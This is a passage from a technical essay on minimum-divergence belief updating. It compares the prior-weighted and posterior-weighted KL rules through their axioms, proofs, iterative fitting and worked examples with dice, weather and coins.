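| Chi-squared | harmonic, 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

Anyone who wants to say that one of these three answers is right needs an argument beyond agreement with Bayes' rule and Jeffrey's rule.

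### Axioms for the posterior-weighted rule

Shore and Johnson tried to provide one by listing conditions that any consistent method of inference should meet. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, state the conditions for the case of a uniform prior:

- Uniqueness: the method gives a single answer.
- Permutation invariance: relabeling the states makes no difference.
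- Subset independence: the receiver can treat separate groups of states through their own conditional distributions or through the full distribution.
- System independence: given independent constraints on independent systems, the receiver can treat the systems one at a time or jointly.
- Maximality: without any information, the answer is the uniform distribution.

For other priors, the condition corresponding to maximality is that the receiver keeps the prior when it already fits the claim. The 1980 axioms omitted this condition, which is the same as Zhao's Stationarity. Johnson and Shore (1983) added it in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation…"*, acknowledging that their result did not follow for a discrete set of states without it.

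System independence is the condition on the list that distinguishes the two directions of the divergence. Both directions give a unique answer on suitable convex sets, do not depend on how outcomes are labeled, and leave the prior unchanged when it already fits the source's claim. Both also respect subset independence when the source fixes the total probability of each group, because the minimization then splits into a separate problem for each group.

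For example, a receiver's prior might give each of two unrelated patients a 50% chance of improving and treat their outcomes as independent. A source then says that each has an 80% chance. The posterior-weighted rule keeps the outcomes independent, so the probability that both improve is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The prior-weighted rule gives 0.671, which makes the outcomes dependent even though neither the prior nor the source suggested a connection. Learning that the first patient had improved would then raise the second patient's chance from 80% to about 84%, and learning that the first had not would lower it to about 64%.

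This looks like a serious mark against the prior-weighted rule. Whether it amounts to inconsistency is another matter. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that the uniqueness proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that a broader class of rules satisfies the reasonable part of the requirements. In Jizba and Korbel's notation, adapted here, these rules maximize

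( Σ q(s)^r )^(1/(1 − r))

for some r > 0. As r approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary maximum-entropy rule. Jizba and Korbel locate the gap in Shore and Johnson's step from independent constraints to an independent posterior. A source that gives no information about a connection between two systems has not said that there is no connection. To get ordinary entropy alone, one has to add "strong system independence", the assumption that disjoint subsystems can always have independent distributions. Jizba and Korbel discuss a pair of quantum bits and particles from proton collisions as cases where other entropies may be appropriate. Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, likewise recommends the wider family for strongly correlated systems, where the assumption often fails.

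Uffink's objection seems stronger against using maximum entropy to choose a first distribution than against updating. A uniform prior over pairs of outcomes makes the two systems independent even if no one has judged that they are. But if a receiver knows that the two patients have nothing to do with each other, learning each patient's chances separately is no reason to abandon that judgment. If the receiver suspects a connection, such as a treatment that may work better than expected for everyone, the prior should include it.

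In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2010) reaches the posterior-weighted rule by elimination, guided by the principle that beliefs should change only as much as the new information requires. The first criterion, locality, is that if the information does not concern some region of states, the probabilities conditional on that region should stay the same. Locality and the requirement that coordinates carry no information leave only measures of the f-divergence form. The last criterion is that systems known to be independent should give the same result whether they are treated separately or jointly. Caticha stresses that this must hold for all independent systems, even infinitely many, and concludes that only the posterior-weighted KL divergence satisfies all the criteria.

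The last criterion distinguishes the two directions of the KL divergence only if the receiver may consider posteriors in which the systems are dependent. If the systems must stay independent, both directions split into a sum with one term per system, so each gives the same answer whether the systems are updated separately or jointly. The two-patient example distinguishes the directions because it lets the receiver introduce dependence between the patients.

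For the die, Caticha's locality criterion requires 2 and 6 to remain equally likely, and both rules satisfy that. The two camps disagree about whether the combined probability of 2 and 6 should stay at 1/3, which the criterion does not require. A defender of the prior-weighted rule could say that changing this probability changes beliefs more than the information required.

### Axioms for the prior-weighted rule

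Zhao's four axioms are about statements of the form "A is at least as likely as B". Besides Stationarity, they include Reduction, which lets the receiver cancel any states that A and B share, and Conservatism, which requires a receiver whose prior contradicts the statement to move just far enough to make A and B equally likely. The posterior-weighted rule satisfies all three in the die example. It satisfies Conservatism whenever A and B both have positive prior probability, because a posterior that overshot equality could move slightly back toward the prior and still fit the claim.

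The disagreement is therefore about the remaining axiom, Exchangeability. Under this axiom, the order of two statements should not matter if they are "orthogonal", meaning that they neither reinforce nor contradict each other. Two statements are orthogonal, for example, if all the states in one comparison lie within a single side of the other. In the die example, the receiver might hear that 1 is at least as likely as {3, 4, 5}, and also that 3 is at least as likely as {4, 5}. With the prior-weighted rule, either order leads to (1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/12, 1/12, 1/6). With the posterior-weighted rule, the final probability of a 1 is 0.323 if the receiver hears the statement about 1 first and 0.314 if the receiver hears it second.

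That is a real defect for someone who updates on one statement at a time and forgets the earlier ones, but not for a receiver who remembers both statements and applies them together. Using it to settle the direction is also somewhat circular, because calling the statements orthogonal already assumes that a comparison inside a group has no bearing on the group as a whole. Under the posterior-weighted rule it does have a bearing, since the comparison between 3 and {4, 5} lowers the total for {3, 4, 5} from 0.5 to 0.485, which affects how that total compares with 1.

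Without Conservatism, Zhao's axioms still leave the probabilities of 2 and 6 unchanged. They let the receiver choose any probability p for a 1 that satisfies the claim, with 3, 4 and 5 sharing the remaining 2/3 − p equally. A "radical" receiver could set p = 2/3 and rule out 3, 4 and 5, while a "neutral" one could set p = 4/9, making 1 twice as likely as the other three together. Conservatism, which connects the axioms to KL divergence, selects p = 1/3.

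Dominiak and colleagues narrow down the f-divergences with a Scale Invariance axiom. It applies to two claims whose restrictions inside an event E are scaled copies of each other and do not interact with the restrictions outside E. The axiom requires the receiver's relative probabilities inside E to be the same for both claims. For instance, someone who hears that complete improvement is at least twice as likely as partial improvement should reach the same ratio between them whether the source puts the total probability of improvement at 40% or 80%. With at least four states, this leaves the α-divergences, for which φ(x) is proportional to (x^α − αx − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1)). The limit α = 0 is the prior-weighted KL divergence, the limit α = 1 is the posterior-weighted one, and α = 2 is chi-squared up to a constant.

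Independence of Irrelevant Events requires that the claim "A is at least as likely as B" not change the combined probability of A and B when the two do not overlap. Together with Scale Invariance, this axiom singles out the prior-weighted KL divergence. A stronger version, covering claims that A is at least ρ times as likely as B for any ρ, singles it out among the f-divergences without Scale Invariance. As the table shows, a receiver who uses an α-divergence replaces a and b with their power mean of order 1 − α, and only the arithmetic mean, at α = 0, preserves their sum as the axiom requires.

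With a uniform prior, the α-divergences with α > 0 give the same answers as Uffink's family with r = α. Two separate lines of work therefore lead to almost the same set of rules but favor different members. Strong system independence leads to α = 1, and Independence of Irrelevant Events leads to α = 0. (Jizba and Korbel exclude r = 0 because they say it violates maximality. That looks like a mistake, since the prior-weighted divergence from a uniform prior is smallest at the uniform distribution.) A receiver cannot have both properties, and has to decide whether it is worse to invent a connection between unrelated systems or to shift probability toward states the source did not mention. The same choice comes up in the Judy Benjamin problem, where the claim gives a conditional probability.

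Leaving the other states alone is attractive for mild comparisons like the one about the die, where the two directions give similar answers anyway. It is much less attractive when the receiver considered one side of the comparison nearly impossible. Suppose a receiver in a warm climate gives rain tomorrow a probability of 50%, snow 0.01% and dry weather the rest. A trusted forecaster says that snow is at least as likely as rain. The prior-weighted rule gives rain and snow 25% each and leaves dry weather at 50%. The posterior-weighted rule gives rain and snow about 1.4% each and dry weather 97%. If the receiver had started with snow at exactly zero, both rules would have made dry weather certain. Under the prior-weighted rule, lowering the initial probability of snow from 0.01% to zero therefore raises the final probability of dry weather by 50 percentage points. Few people know their own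 opinions about remote possibilities that precisely, so the posterior-weighted rule is the safer choice for claims of this kind.

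## Computing the closest distribution for one claim or several

If a source gives the probability of an event, the receiver only has to multiply the probabilities of all states inside the event by one factor and those of all states outside it by another. A claimed average takes more work. Suppose the receiver thinks a die is fair, so the average roll is 3.5, and a source says the average is 4.5. The claim doesn't give a new probability for any face or group of faces, and the closest distribution multiplies each face's probability by a different factor.

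Let x_i be the value of the quantity in state i and c its claimed expected value. Assume that every state has a positive prior probability and that c lies strictly between the smallest and largest values of x. At the minimum, no small change that keeps the constraints satisfied can lower the divergence. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the slope of the divergence with respect to each q_i must therefore be a weighted sum of the slopes of the two constraints. The slope is 1 for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, and x_i for the constraint on the claimed average.

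For the posterior-weighted divergence, the slope is ln(q_i/μ_i) + 1. Setting it equal to α + βx_i and solving for q_i gives

q_i = μ_i exp(βx_i) / Z, where Z = Σ μ_j exp(βx_j).

The receiver then has to find β. The average of x under this distribution changes with β at a rate equal to the variance of x, so it rises as β rises, and exactly one β gives the average c. There is usually no formula for this β, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. For the die, β is about 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower face.

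For the prior-weighted divergence, the slope is −μ_i/q_i, so the ratio μ_i/q_i must be a linear function of x_i. Write it as α + β(x_i − c). Multiplying by q_i and summing over the states gives 1 on the left and α on the right, since the average of x_i − c is zero. So α = 1 and

q_i = μ_i / (1 + β(x_i − c)).

Here β has to satisfy Σ μ_i(x_i − c)/(1 + β(x_i − c)) = 0, with every denominator positive. For the die, that restricts β to values between −2/3 and 2/7. Over this range the sum falls steadily from plus infinity to minus infinity, so there is one solution, about −0.383. (Requiring only that the probabilities add up to 1 is not enough, because β = 0 also does that and returns the prior.)

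| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Posterior-weighted | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.348 |
| Prior-weighted | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.106 | 0.140 | 0.206 | 0.392 |

The prior-weighted rule gives more probability to both extremes. It penalizes small posterior probabilities heavily, so it keeps 1 and 2 more likely than the other rule does. To bring the average up to 4.5, it then has to put more probability on 6, 39% compared with 35% under the other rule.

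If the source says that the average is *at least* 4.5, the answers are the same, because the prior average is below the bound. With several one-sided claims, each bound has its own nonnegative multiplier, which is zero if the updated average is strictly above the bound. *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* (2021) reduces this case to minimizing an average of exponentials under the prior. With finitely many states, the receiver chooses multipliers β_k ≥ 0 to minimize Σ μ_i exp(Σ β_k(x_ik − c_k)), where x_ik is the value of the k-th quantity in state i and c_k is its claimed lower bound. This is usually easier than searching over distributions, since a problem with a thousand states and three claims has only three unknowns.

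### Existence and uniqueness

These calculations assume that there is a closest distribution to find. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, proves this for the posterior-weighted divergence whenever the claim set I is convex and closed and has a member with finite divergence from the prior. The proof uses an identity for two members p and q and their midpoint m:

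D(p||μ) + D(q||μ) = 2D(m||μ) + D(p||m) + D(q||m).

Let d be the greatest lower bound of the divergences D(p||μ) for p in I, and take a sequence of members of I whose divergences approach d. Any two members p and q with midpoint m satisfy D(p||μ) + D(q||μ) = 2D(m||μ) + D(p||m) + D(q||m). If p and q are far along the sequence, the left side is close to 2d. Since I is convex, it contains m, so 2D(m||μ) is at least 2d, and D(p||m) and D(q||m) must be close to zero. The sum of the absolute differences between p and m is at most the square root of 2D(p||m), and the same holds for q, so members far along the sequence are close to one another and the sequence converges to a limit q*. Since I is closed, it contains q*, so D(q*||μ) is at least d. It is also at most d, because the divergence of a limit is never greater than the limit of the divergences, so D(q*||μ) = d.

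There is only one closest member, because the midpoint of any two would be closer still.

With finitely many states, existence also follows because a continuous function has a minimum on a closed and bounded set. Csiszár's argument also works for infinitely many states, but the distributions that match a claimed average of an unbounded quantity may then not form a closed set, and Csiszár treats that case separately.

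When there are finitely many states, all with positive prior probability, every q_i is bounded away from zero across the members whose prior-weighted divergence is below a given finite level. The divergence is continuous on those members, so it has a minimum, which is unique for the same reason.

### The Pythagorean inequality

If q* is the posterior-weighted answer, then every q in a convex claim set satisfies

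D(q||μ) ≥ D(q||q*) + D(q*||μ).

The name comes from an analogy with geometry in which divergence corresponds to squared distance. If a triangle's angle at q* is at least 90 degrees, the squared length of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squared lengths of the other two.

The proof starts with a small move from q* toward q. The new point is still in the claim set, so its divergence from the prior cannot be lower than that of q*. The initial slope along this path, Σ (q(s) − q*(s)) ln(q*(s)/μ(s)), is therefore at least zero, and rearranging gives the inequality. The tutorial *Information Theory and Statistics* uses the same argument to show that the rule never excludes a state unless the claim forces it to. If q* gave zero probability to a state that has positive probability under q, the initial slope would be minus infinity, but it must be at least zero.

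The inequality implies that accepting a true claim improves the receiver's beliefs by at least a known amount. Suppose q is the true distribution and beliefs are scored by the logarithm of the probability they give to the actual outcome. On average, the prior scores D(q||μ) below the best possible score, and q* scores D(q||q*) below it. By the inequality, switching to q* gains at least D(q*||μ) on average, whichever member of the claim set is true. No other posterior r can guarantee as much, because q* might be the true distribution, in which case r would gain only D(q*||μ) − D(q*||r).

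When a claim gives an exact average, the inequality becomes an equality, because the receiver can also move slightly from q* directly away from q without leaving the claim set. In the die example, the expected gain is 0.178 for every true distribution with an average of 4.5.

The prior-weighted answer has a weaker guarantee. A counterpart theorem in *Information Theory and Statistics* implies that D(q||q*) is at most D(q||μ) when q* is the prior-weighted answer, so accepting a true claim never makes the expected score worse. But the gain can be very small. If the die shows only 4 and 5, equally often, the prior-weighted answer gains 0.019. If it shows 1 in 30% of rolls and 6 in the other 70%, the gain is 0.343, almost twice that of the posterior-weighted answer. The posterior-weighted rule is the better choice for a receiver who wants protection against the worst case, but one who suspects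 that the die favors its extreme faces has some reason to prefer the prior-weighted rule.

Both guarantees depend on the claim being true. They also require a convex claim set, so they do not apply to a finite list of candidates.

### Two claims in two orders

Let E be rain tomorrow in one town and F rain in a neighboring town. The receiver's prior gives 0.4 to rain in both, 0.1 to rain only in the first, 0.1 to rain only in the second and 0.4 to rain in neither. One source then says that P(E) = 0.8, and another that P(F) = 0.3. For a single claim of this kind, both directions of the divergence give the answer from Jeffrey's rule, but the order of the two claims matters:

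| | Both | Only E | Only F | Neither | P(E) | P(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E first, then F | 0.282 | 0.350 | 0.018 | 0.350 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| F first, then E | 0.505 | 0.295 | 0.019 | 0.181 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Both claims together (posterior-weighted) | 0.293 | 0.507 | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Because the receiver expects the two towns to have similar weather, raising P(E) to 0.8 also raises P(F), from 0.5 to 0.68. Lowering P(F) to 0.3 to match the second claim then reduces P(E) to 0.63, so the receiver no longer accepts the first claim. If the prior had treated the two towns as independent, updating on one would not have changed the other, and the order would not have mattered.

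Whether this is a fault depends on what the second source meant. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, argue that the receiver should apply claims one after another if the new claim replaces the old one, and together if the old one is still valid. In the two-town example, a forecast for the second town gives no reason to discard the forecast for the first, so the last row of the table gives the right answer.

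Giffin and Caticha illustrate the choice between applying information in sequence and applying it together with a factory that makes loaded dice, which vary from one to the next. On average, a 2 is twice as likely as a 5. A customer who buys one die and tosses it should use the factory average first and the tosses second. The average is a sensible starting point, but it describes the factory, so enough tosses should be able to move the customer's beliefs about this die away from it. A quality engineer who tosses randomly chosen dice to learn about the factory's output should apply the average and the tosses together, so that the final beliefs still respect the average.

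In both cases the posterior for the face probabilities θ is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the tosses times exp(βf(θ)), where f(θ) is the probability of a 2 minus twice the probability of a 5. The customer chooses β to make the average of f zero before the tosses, and the engineer chooses β to make that average zero after them. Processing the tosses first and the average second gives the engineer's answer, so a customer who used that order would force the beliefs about one die to match the factory average, however many tosses gave evidence against it.

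### Cycling through the claims

A receiver who wants both forecasts to hold can keep updating on each in turn. The table gives the probability of the other event after each update.

| Round | P(F) after setting P(E) to 0.8 | P(E) after setting P(F) to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.782 |
| 3 | 0.306 | 0.798 |
| 4 | 0.301 | 0.800 |

Statisticians call this iterative proportional fitting. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan introduced it in 1940 to adjust a table of sample counts to known row and column totals. In 1968 C. T. Ireland and Solomon Kullback showed that each adjustment finds the distribution that matches one set of totals and is closest by the posterior-weighted divergence. Csiszár found a gap in their proof of convergence and gave a new proof that covers any exact linear claims on finitely many states, including claimed averages. His proof requires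 only that some distribution satisfies all the claims and has finite divergence from the prior.

The convergence proof in *Information Theory and Statistics* is short. Let q be any distribution that satisfies both claims, and let q_n be the receiver's distribution after n updates, starting from q_0 = μ. Because the claims are exact, the Pythagorean relation is an equality at every step:

D(q||q_(n−1)) = D(q||q_n) + D(q_n||q_(n−1)).

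Each update therefore brings the receiver closer to every distribution q that satisfies both claims, by an amount equal to the size of the update. The sizes of the updates sum to at most D(q||μ), which is finite for some q, so they must shrink to zero. Any limit of the process must satisfy both claims, because the receiver keeps returning to each claim set and eventually hardly moves between visits.

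Adding up the equation over all the updates gives D(q||μ) = D(q||q_∞) + T, where T is their total size and q_∞ is a limit. Substituting q_∞ for q shows that T = D(q_∞||μ). No q that satisfies both claims is therefore closer to the prior than q_∞, which makes q_∞ the joint posterior-weighted answer. The same holds for every limit, and there is only one closest distribution, so the process converges to it. In the rain example, the first five updates have sizes 0.193, 0.302, 0.066, 0.010 and 0.001. They add up to about 0.573, which is the divergence of the joint answer from the prior.

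If the claims contradict each other, the process does not converge. A receiver who applies the claims P(E) = 0.8 and P(E) = 0.3 in turn will switch between the two values forever.

Cycling is less convenient for claimed averages, because every update requires a new search for β. Darroch and Ratcliff (1972), in *Generalized Iterative Scaling for Log-Linear Models*, developed a method that avoids the search. In the version that *Information Theory and Statistics* describes, the receiver first rewrites the claims in terms of non-negative quantities that add up to 1 in every state. For the die these could be (i − 1)/5 and (6 − i)/5 for face i, with claimed averages of 0.7 and 0.3. Each step compares the claimed averages with the current ones, which are both 0.5 under the prior, and multiplies the number attached to face i by

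(0.7/0.5)^((i − 1)/5) × (0.3/0.5)^((6 − i)/5).

Later steps replace 0.5 with the current averages. When the numbers are rescaled to add up to 1, the average roll rises from 3.5 to 3.99 after one step and 4.23 after two, and it converges to 4.5.

Cycling through the claims does not in general find the joint *prior-weighted* answer. When a single claim gives the probability of an event, minimizing either direction of the divergence produces the same update, so a receiver who uses the prior-weighted rule at each step still ends up at the posterior-weighted answer in the last row of the rain table. Minimizing D(μ||q) under both claims at once gives about (0.272, 0.528, 0.028, 0.172), where "rain only in the second town" is four times as likely as in the posterior-weighted answer.

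The reason is a property that, according to *Information Theory and Statistics*, the posterior-weighted KL divergence alone has among the f-divergences. If the receiver has already updated on the first forecast and now applies both forecasts together, the posterior-weighted rule gives the same result as starting again from the original prior. With the prior-weighted rule, the probability of rain in both towns is 0.272 starting from the original prior but 0.286 starting from the updated distribution. The posterior-weighted rule is therefore practical for anyone who updates often, because they can forget the original prior as long as all the earlier claims are exact and they remember those that still apply.

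### Recency bias and repetition

The agent in Zhao's model remembers only its current distribution, which it updates on each new statement of the form "A is at least as likely as B". A new statement can undo the effect of an earlier one, which Zhao calls recency bias. This happens when the prior contradicts a first statement, the agent accepts that statement, and a second one makes the agent's beliefs contradict the first again.

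In Zhao's example, three states have prior probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The first statement is that state 2 is at least as likely as state 3, and the second is that state 1 is at least as likely as state 2. The prior-weighted rule moves the agent's beliefs to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and then to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), where state 2 is again less likely than state 3. Hearing the first statement again gives (0.3, 0.35, 0.35), which violates the second. If the agent keeps hearing the two statements in turn, its beliefs violate one of them after every update, but the violations get smaller and the beliefs converge to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which satisfies both.

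Zhao proves that every rule satisfying Exchangeability, Stationarity and Reduction has recency bias for some prior and pair of statements, except the "radical" rule, which reduces the less favored event to probability zero. But if a radical agent hears that an event is at least as likely as its complement, it becomes certain of the event and then has to ignore the opposite statement, even though a probability of one half would satisfy both. The "neutral" rule, which makes the favored event twice as likely as the other, does no better with these two statements. If they keep alternating, the event's probability jumps between 2/3 and 1/3 forever.

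The prior-weighted rule does converge, a result Zhao calls a "qualitative law of large numbers". Suppose some distribution satisfies every statement in a finite collection and gives zero probability to every event the prior excluded. If the agent keeps hearing every statement, with a fixed maximum number of steps between repetitions, its beliefs converge to a distribution that satisfies them all. The name is somewhat too strong, because many distributions may satisfy the statements and the limit need not be the true one.

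The limit also doesn't have to be the closest distribution to the prior that satisfies all the statements. Suppose the prior is (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), and the agent hears that state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and then that it is at least as likely as state 3. Applying the statements in that order gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and then (0.375, 0.25, 0.375). Both statements now hold, so repeating them changes nothing. The opposite order ends at (0.35, 0.35, 0.3). Applying both statements together gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is closer to the prior than the final result of either order.

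The posterior-weighted rule also stops too early in this example. Csiszár's theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only exact claims, and these claims are inequalities. The first update may move more probability than is needed once the second is applied, and repeating the updates never moves the excess back. Dykstra's algorithm, a modified procedure, corrects this by undoing a claim's previous adjustment before applying that claim again.

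A Bayesian with a joint prior over states and messages learns nothing from hearing an old message again, having already taken it into account. In Zhao's model, repeating a statement matters only when another statement has intervened and undone its effect, so repetition substitutes for memory.

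## Selecting from a list of claimed distributions, and when mixtures lie closer

Sometimes a source narrows the possible distributions to a short list. In an example from Dominiak and colleagues, a policymaker has the prior μ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) over three states, and a scientific panel reports that the true distribution is either π = (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) or π' = (0.335, 0.405, 0.26). The policymaker can apply the minimum-divergence rule without calculus by computing the divergence for each candidate and picking the candidate with the smaller value.

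| Distribution | Prior-weighted divergence | Posterior-weighted divergence |
|---|---|---|
| π = (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) | 0.0241 | 0.0234 |
| π' = (0.335, 0.405, 0.26) | 0.0238 | 0.0249 |
| Equal mixture = (0.3175, 0.39, 0.2925) | 0.0213 | 0.0216 |

The prior-weighted rule picks π' and the posterior-weighted rule picks π, both by small margins. The equal mixture is closer to the prior than either candidate is, in both directions of the divergence, but the panel's statement, taken literally, does not allow it.

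### How far away a mixture can be

Both directions of the KL divergence are f-divergences, of the form Σ μ(s) φ( q(s)/μ(s) ). For the prior-weighted one, φ is −ln. This function is convex, which means that the straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph. So for positive x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

−ln(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ −λ ln x − (1 − λ) ln y.

Substituting x = q1(s)/μ(s) and y = q2(s)/μ(s), multiplying by μ(s) and adding up over the states gives

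D(μ||λq1 + (1 − λ)q2) ≤ λD(μ||q1) + (1 − λ)D(μ||q2).

If a candidate gives zero to a state with positive prior probability, the right side is infinite and the inequality holds trivially.

For the posterior-weighted divergence, φ(t) = t ln t, with φ(0) = 0. Its second derivative is 1/t, which is positive, so it is convex too, and the same steps give

D(λq1 + (1 − λ)q2||μ) ≤ λD(q1||μ) + (1 − λ)D(q2||μ).

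*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) contains a stronger result that mixes the priors as well as the candidates. If two people have different priors and each considers a different candidate, the distance between the average prior and the average candidate is at most the average of the two people's distances between prior and candidate.

A mixture's distance from the prior is at most the weighted average of the candidates' distances, so a mixture is never farther from the prior than the farther candidate. Because −ln and t ln t are strictly convex, the inequality is strict if both candidates have positive weight, both distances are finite, and the candidates differ on some state with positive prior probability. If two candidates meet these conditions and are equally far from the prior, every mixture that gives both positive weight is strictly closer to the prior than either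 candidate.

A mixture is not always closer to the prior than the nearer candidate is. In the panel example, the inequality guarantees only that the equal mixture has a prior-weighted divergence below 0.0240, the average of the two candidates' divergences. The divergence of π' is already lower than that, at 0.0238, so it takes a direct calculation to show that the mixture is in fact closer than π'. Mixing makes things worse if, for example, a patient puts the risk of heart disease at 12% and hears that it is either 17% or 30%, because every mixture lies between 17% and 30% and is therefore farther from 12% than 17% is.

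A mixture can also be much closer to the prior than either candidate. Suppose the patient in the treatment example, with the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), hears from one doctor that the distribution is (0, 0.6, 0.4) and from another that it is (0.7, 0.3, 0). Each doctor rules out a state that the patient considers possible, so both candidates have an infinite prior-weighted divergence. Any mixture that gives both some weight has a finite divergence. The closest mixture gives the first doctor's distribution a weight of about 0.36 and has a divergence of 0.028.

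### When a small step helps

The receiver can find out whether any mixture beats a candidate q1 by looking at the first small step toward q2. Replace q1 with (1 − t)q1 + tq2 and let t increase from zero. The prior-weighted divergence initially changes at the rate

−Σ μ_i (q2_i − q1_i)/q1_i = 1 − Σ μ_i q2_i/q1_i,

so a small step helps only if Σ μ_i q2_i/q1_i is greater than 1. Otherwise no mixture helps at all, because a convex function that does not fall at first never falls later. For the heart patient, the sum for a step from 17% toward 30% is 0.12 × 0.30/0.17 + 0.88 × 0.70/0.83, or about 0.954, so the patient should stay at 17%. For a step from π' toward π it is about 1.011, and the divergence keeps falling until π has a weight of about 0.48.

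For the posterior-weighted rule, a step from q1 toward q2 helps exactly when

D(q2||μ) < D(q2||q1) + D(q1||μ).

This reverses the Pythagorean inequality, which holds when q1 is the closest member of a convex set. If the inequality fails, some mixture must be closer. In the panel example, the closest mixture in this direction gives π a weight of about 0.57.

The two versions of the rule therefore choose different candidates from the list but nearly the same mixture. The prior-weighted rule gives about (0.318, 0.391, 0.291) and the posterior-weighted rule about (0.315, 0.388, 0.297). The choice of direction matters much more when mixtures are not allowed, because a tiny difference in distance then decides between two clearly different candidates.

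The small-step condition can also be interpreted in terms of bets. *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (Lardy, Grünwald and Harremoës, 2023) restates a theorem by Li that implies Σ μ_i q_i/q*_i ≤ 1 for every q in a convex claim set, where q* is the member with the smallest prior-weighted divergence. If a bet multiplies the stake by μ(s)/q*(s) when state s occurs, the stake does not grow on average when any member of the claim set is the true distribution. If the prior is the true distribution, the logarithm of the stake grows by D(μ||q*) per observation on average. No other bet achieves a higher rate while keeping the expected stake from growing under every member of the claim set.

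The smallest prior-weighted divergence is thus the rate at which a sceptical receiver could hope to collect evidence against the whole claim. If the panel's claim includes all mixtures of π and π', the rate is 0.0213, and multiplying the stake by 20 would take roughly 140 observations. Choosing π' from the list without mixtures does not give the same protection against misleading evidence. If π is true, a bet that pays μ(s)/π'(s) gains about 1.1% per observation on average, which could look like evidence against the panel even though the panel was right.

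### Ties and jumps

Exact ties are most likely when the prior is symmetrical. Suppose a receiver thinks three states are equally likely, and a source says that their probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, without saying which state has which probability. The list has six candidates, one for each way of assigning the probabilities, and all six have the same KL divergence from the prior, in either direction. Breaking the tie with a fixed ranking of distributions gives a single answer, but it makes the receiver 50% confident in one particular state without any evidence that favors it.

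Dominiak and colleagues treat the ranking as part of the receiver's psychology and prove that the receiver's choices between bets would reveal it uniquely. That seems reasonable for describing how people behave, but it does not help a receiver decide what to believe. An earlier draft, *Minimum Distance Belief Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021), allowed unions of separate ranges, which the 2026 version excludes. The exclusion avoids assumptions about how people compare disconnected ranges.

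Near-ties are more common than exact ties, and they make the posterior jump. The prior-weighted divergence of π minus that of π' is

Σ μ(s) ln( π'(s)/π(s) ),

because the terms that contain only the prior cancel. The receiver picks π' when this sum is positive. At the prior (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) it is only 0.00028, and at (0.399, 0.3, 0.301) it is slightly negative. Moving a tenth of a percentage point from the first state to the third in the prior therefore changes the posterior from π' to π, which raises the probability of the third state from 26% to 32.5%. If the claim allows mixtures, the same change in the prior raises it by only about 0.1 percentage points.

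Since the sum is linear in μ, the boundary between the priors that lead to π and those that lead to π' is a straight line in the triangle of all priors over three states. If two people both choose π', anyone whose prior is an average of theirs also chooses π'. With the posterior-weighted rule, the boundary is linear in the logarithms of the prior probabilities, so it is generally curved, and two people can choose the same candidate even though an average of their priors leads to a different one. For longer lists, *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) gives efficient methods for mapping which candidate is nearest to each point.

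If the rule selects a candidate from a long list, it also still selects that candidate after the source strikes out any of the others. For Dominiak and colleagues, this follows from the axiom of Informational Betweenness, which requires that if a broad claim and a narrower one lead to the same beliefs, any claim in between does too. Suppose a receiver who started at 50% hears that the chance of improvement is 30%, 60% or 90%. The nearest candidate is 60%. If the source then rules out 90%, the receiver stays at 60%. Someone who gave the three figures equal weight would also be at 60% after hearing the list, but would then drop to 45%. Dropping seems right, since the source has removed the most optimistic possibility.

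### When the prior is a mixture of the candidates

Suppose a receiver thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, and a source says that its chance of heads is either 20% or 80%. The two candidates are equally close to the receiver's prior, and applying the rule to the list alone makes the receiver adopt one of them. If the claim allows mixtures, the claim set includes the prior, because 50% is the average of 20% and 80%, so the receiver's probability of heads on the next toss stays at 50%.

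A receiver with no reason to favor either bias does better by staying at 50%. If the two biases are equally likely and beliefs are scored by the logarithm of the probability they give to the outcome, adopting 80% lowers the average score by 0.416 per toss compared with knowing the true bias. Staying at 50% lowers it by 0.193. Dominiak and colleagues have a version of their theory that excludes finite lists when the prior is a mixture of the listed distributions, so that version would not apply to this example.

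The receiver has still learned something, but a description of a single toss has no room for it. Take two tosses instead, and suppose the receiver initially considers them independent, with a probability of 0.25 for each of the four outcomes. A coin with a 20% chance of heads gives two heads a probability of 0.04 and two tails 0.64, and a coin with an 80% chance reverses these figures. Each mixed outcome has a probability of 0.16 in both cases. No mixture of the two candidates gives the prior now. By symmetry the closest one, in either direction, weights them equally:

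| | Two heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Closest mixture | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Each toss on its own still has a 50% chance of heads, but after one head the chance of another is 0.34/0.5, or 68%. A receiver who wants to use the claim for more than one observation should therefore describe the states in terms of several observations before updating.

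If the receiver already believed that the coin had one of these two biases and considered them equally likely, the prior for two tosses was already the second row of the table. The source has then told the receiver nothing new, so the receiver is right to leave the prior unchanged.

### What a Bayesian does with a list

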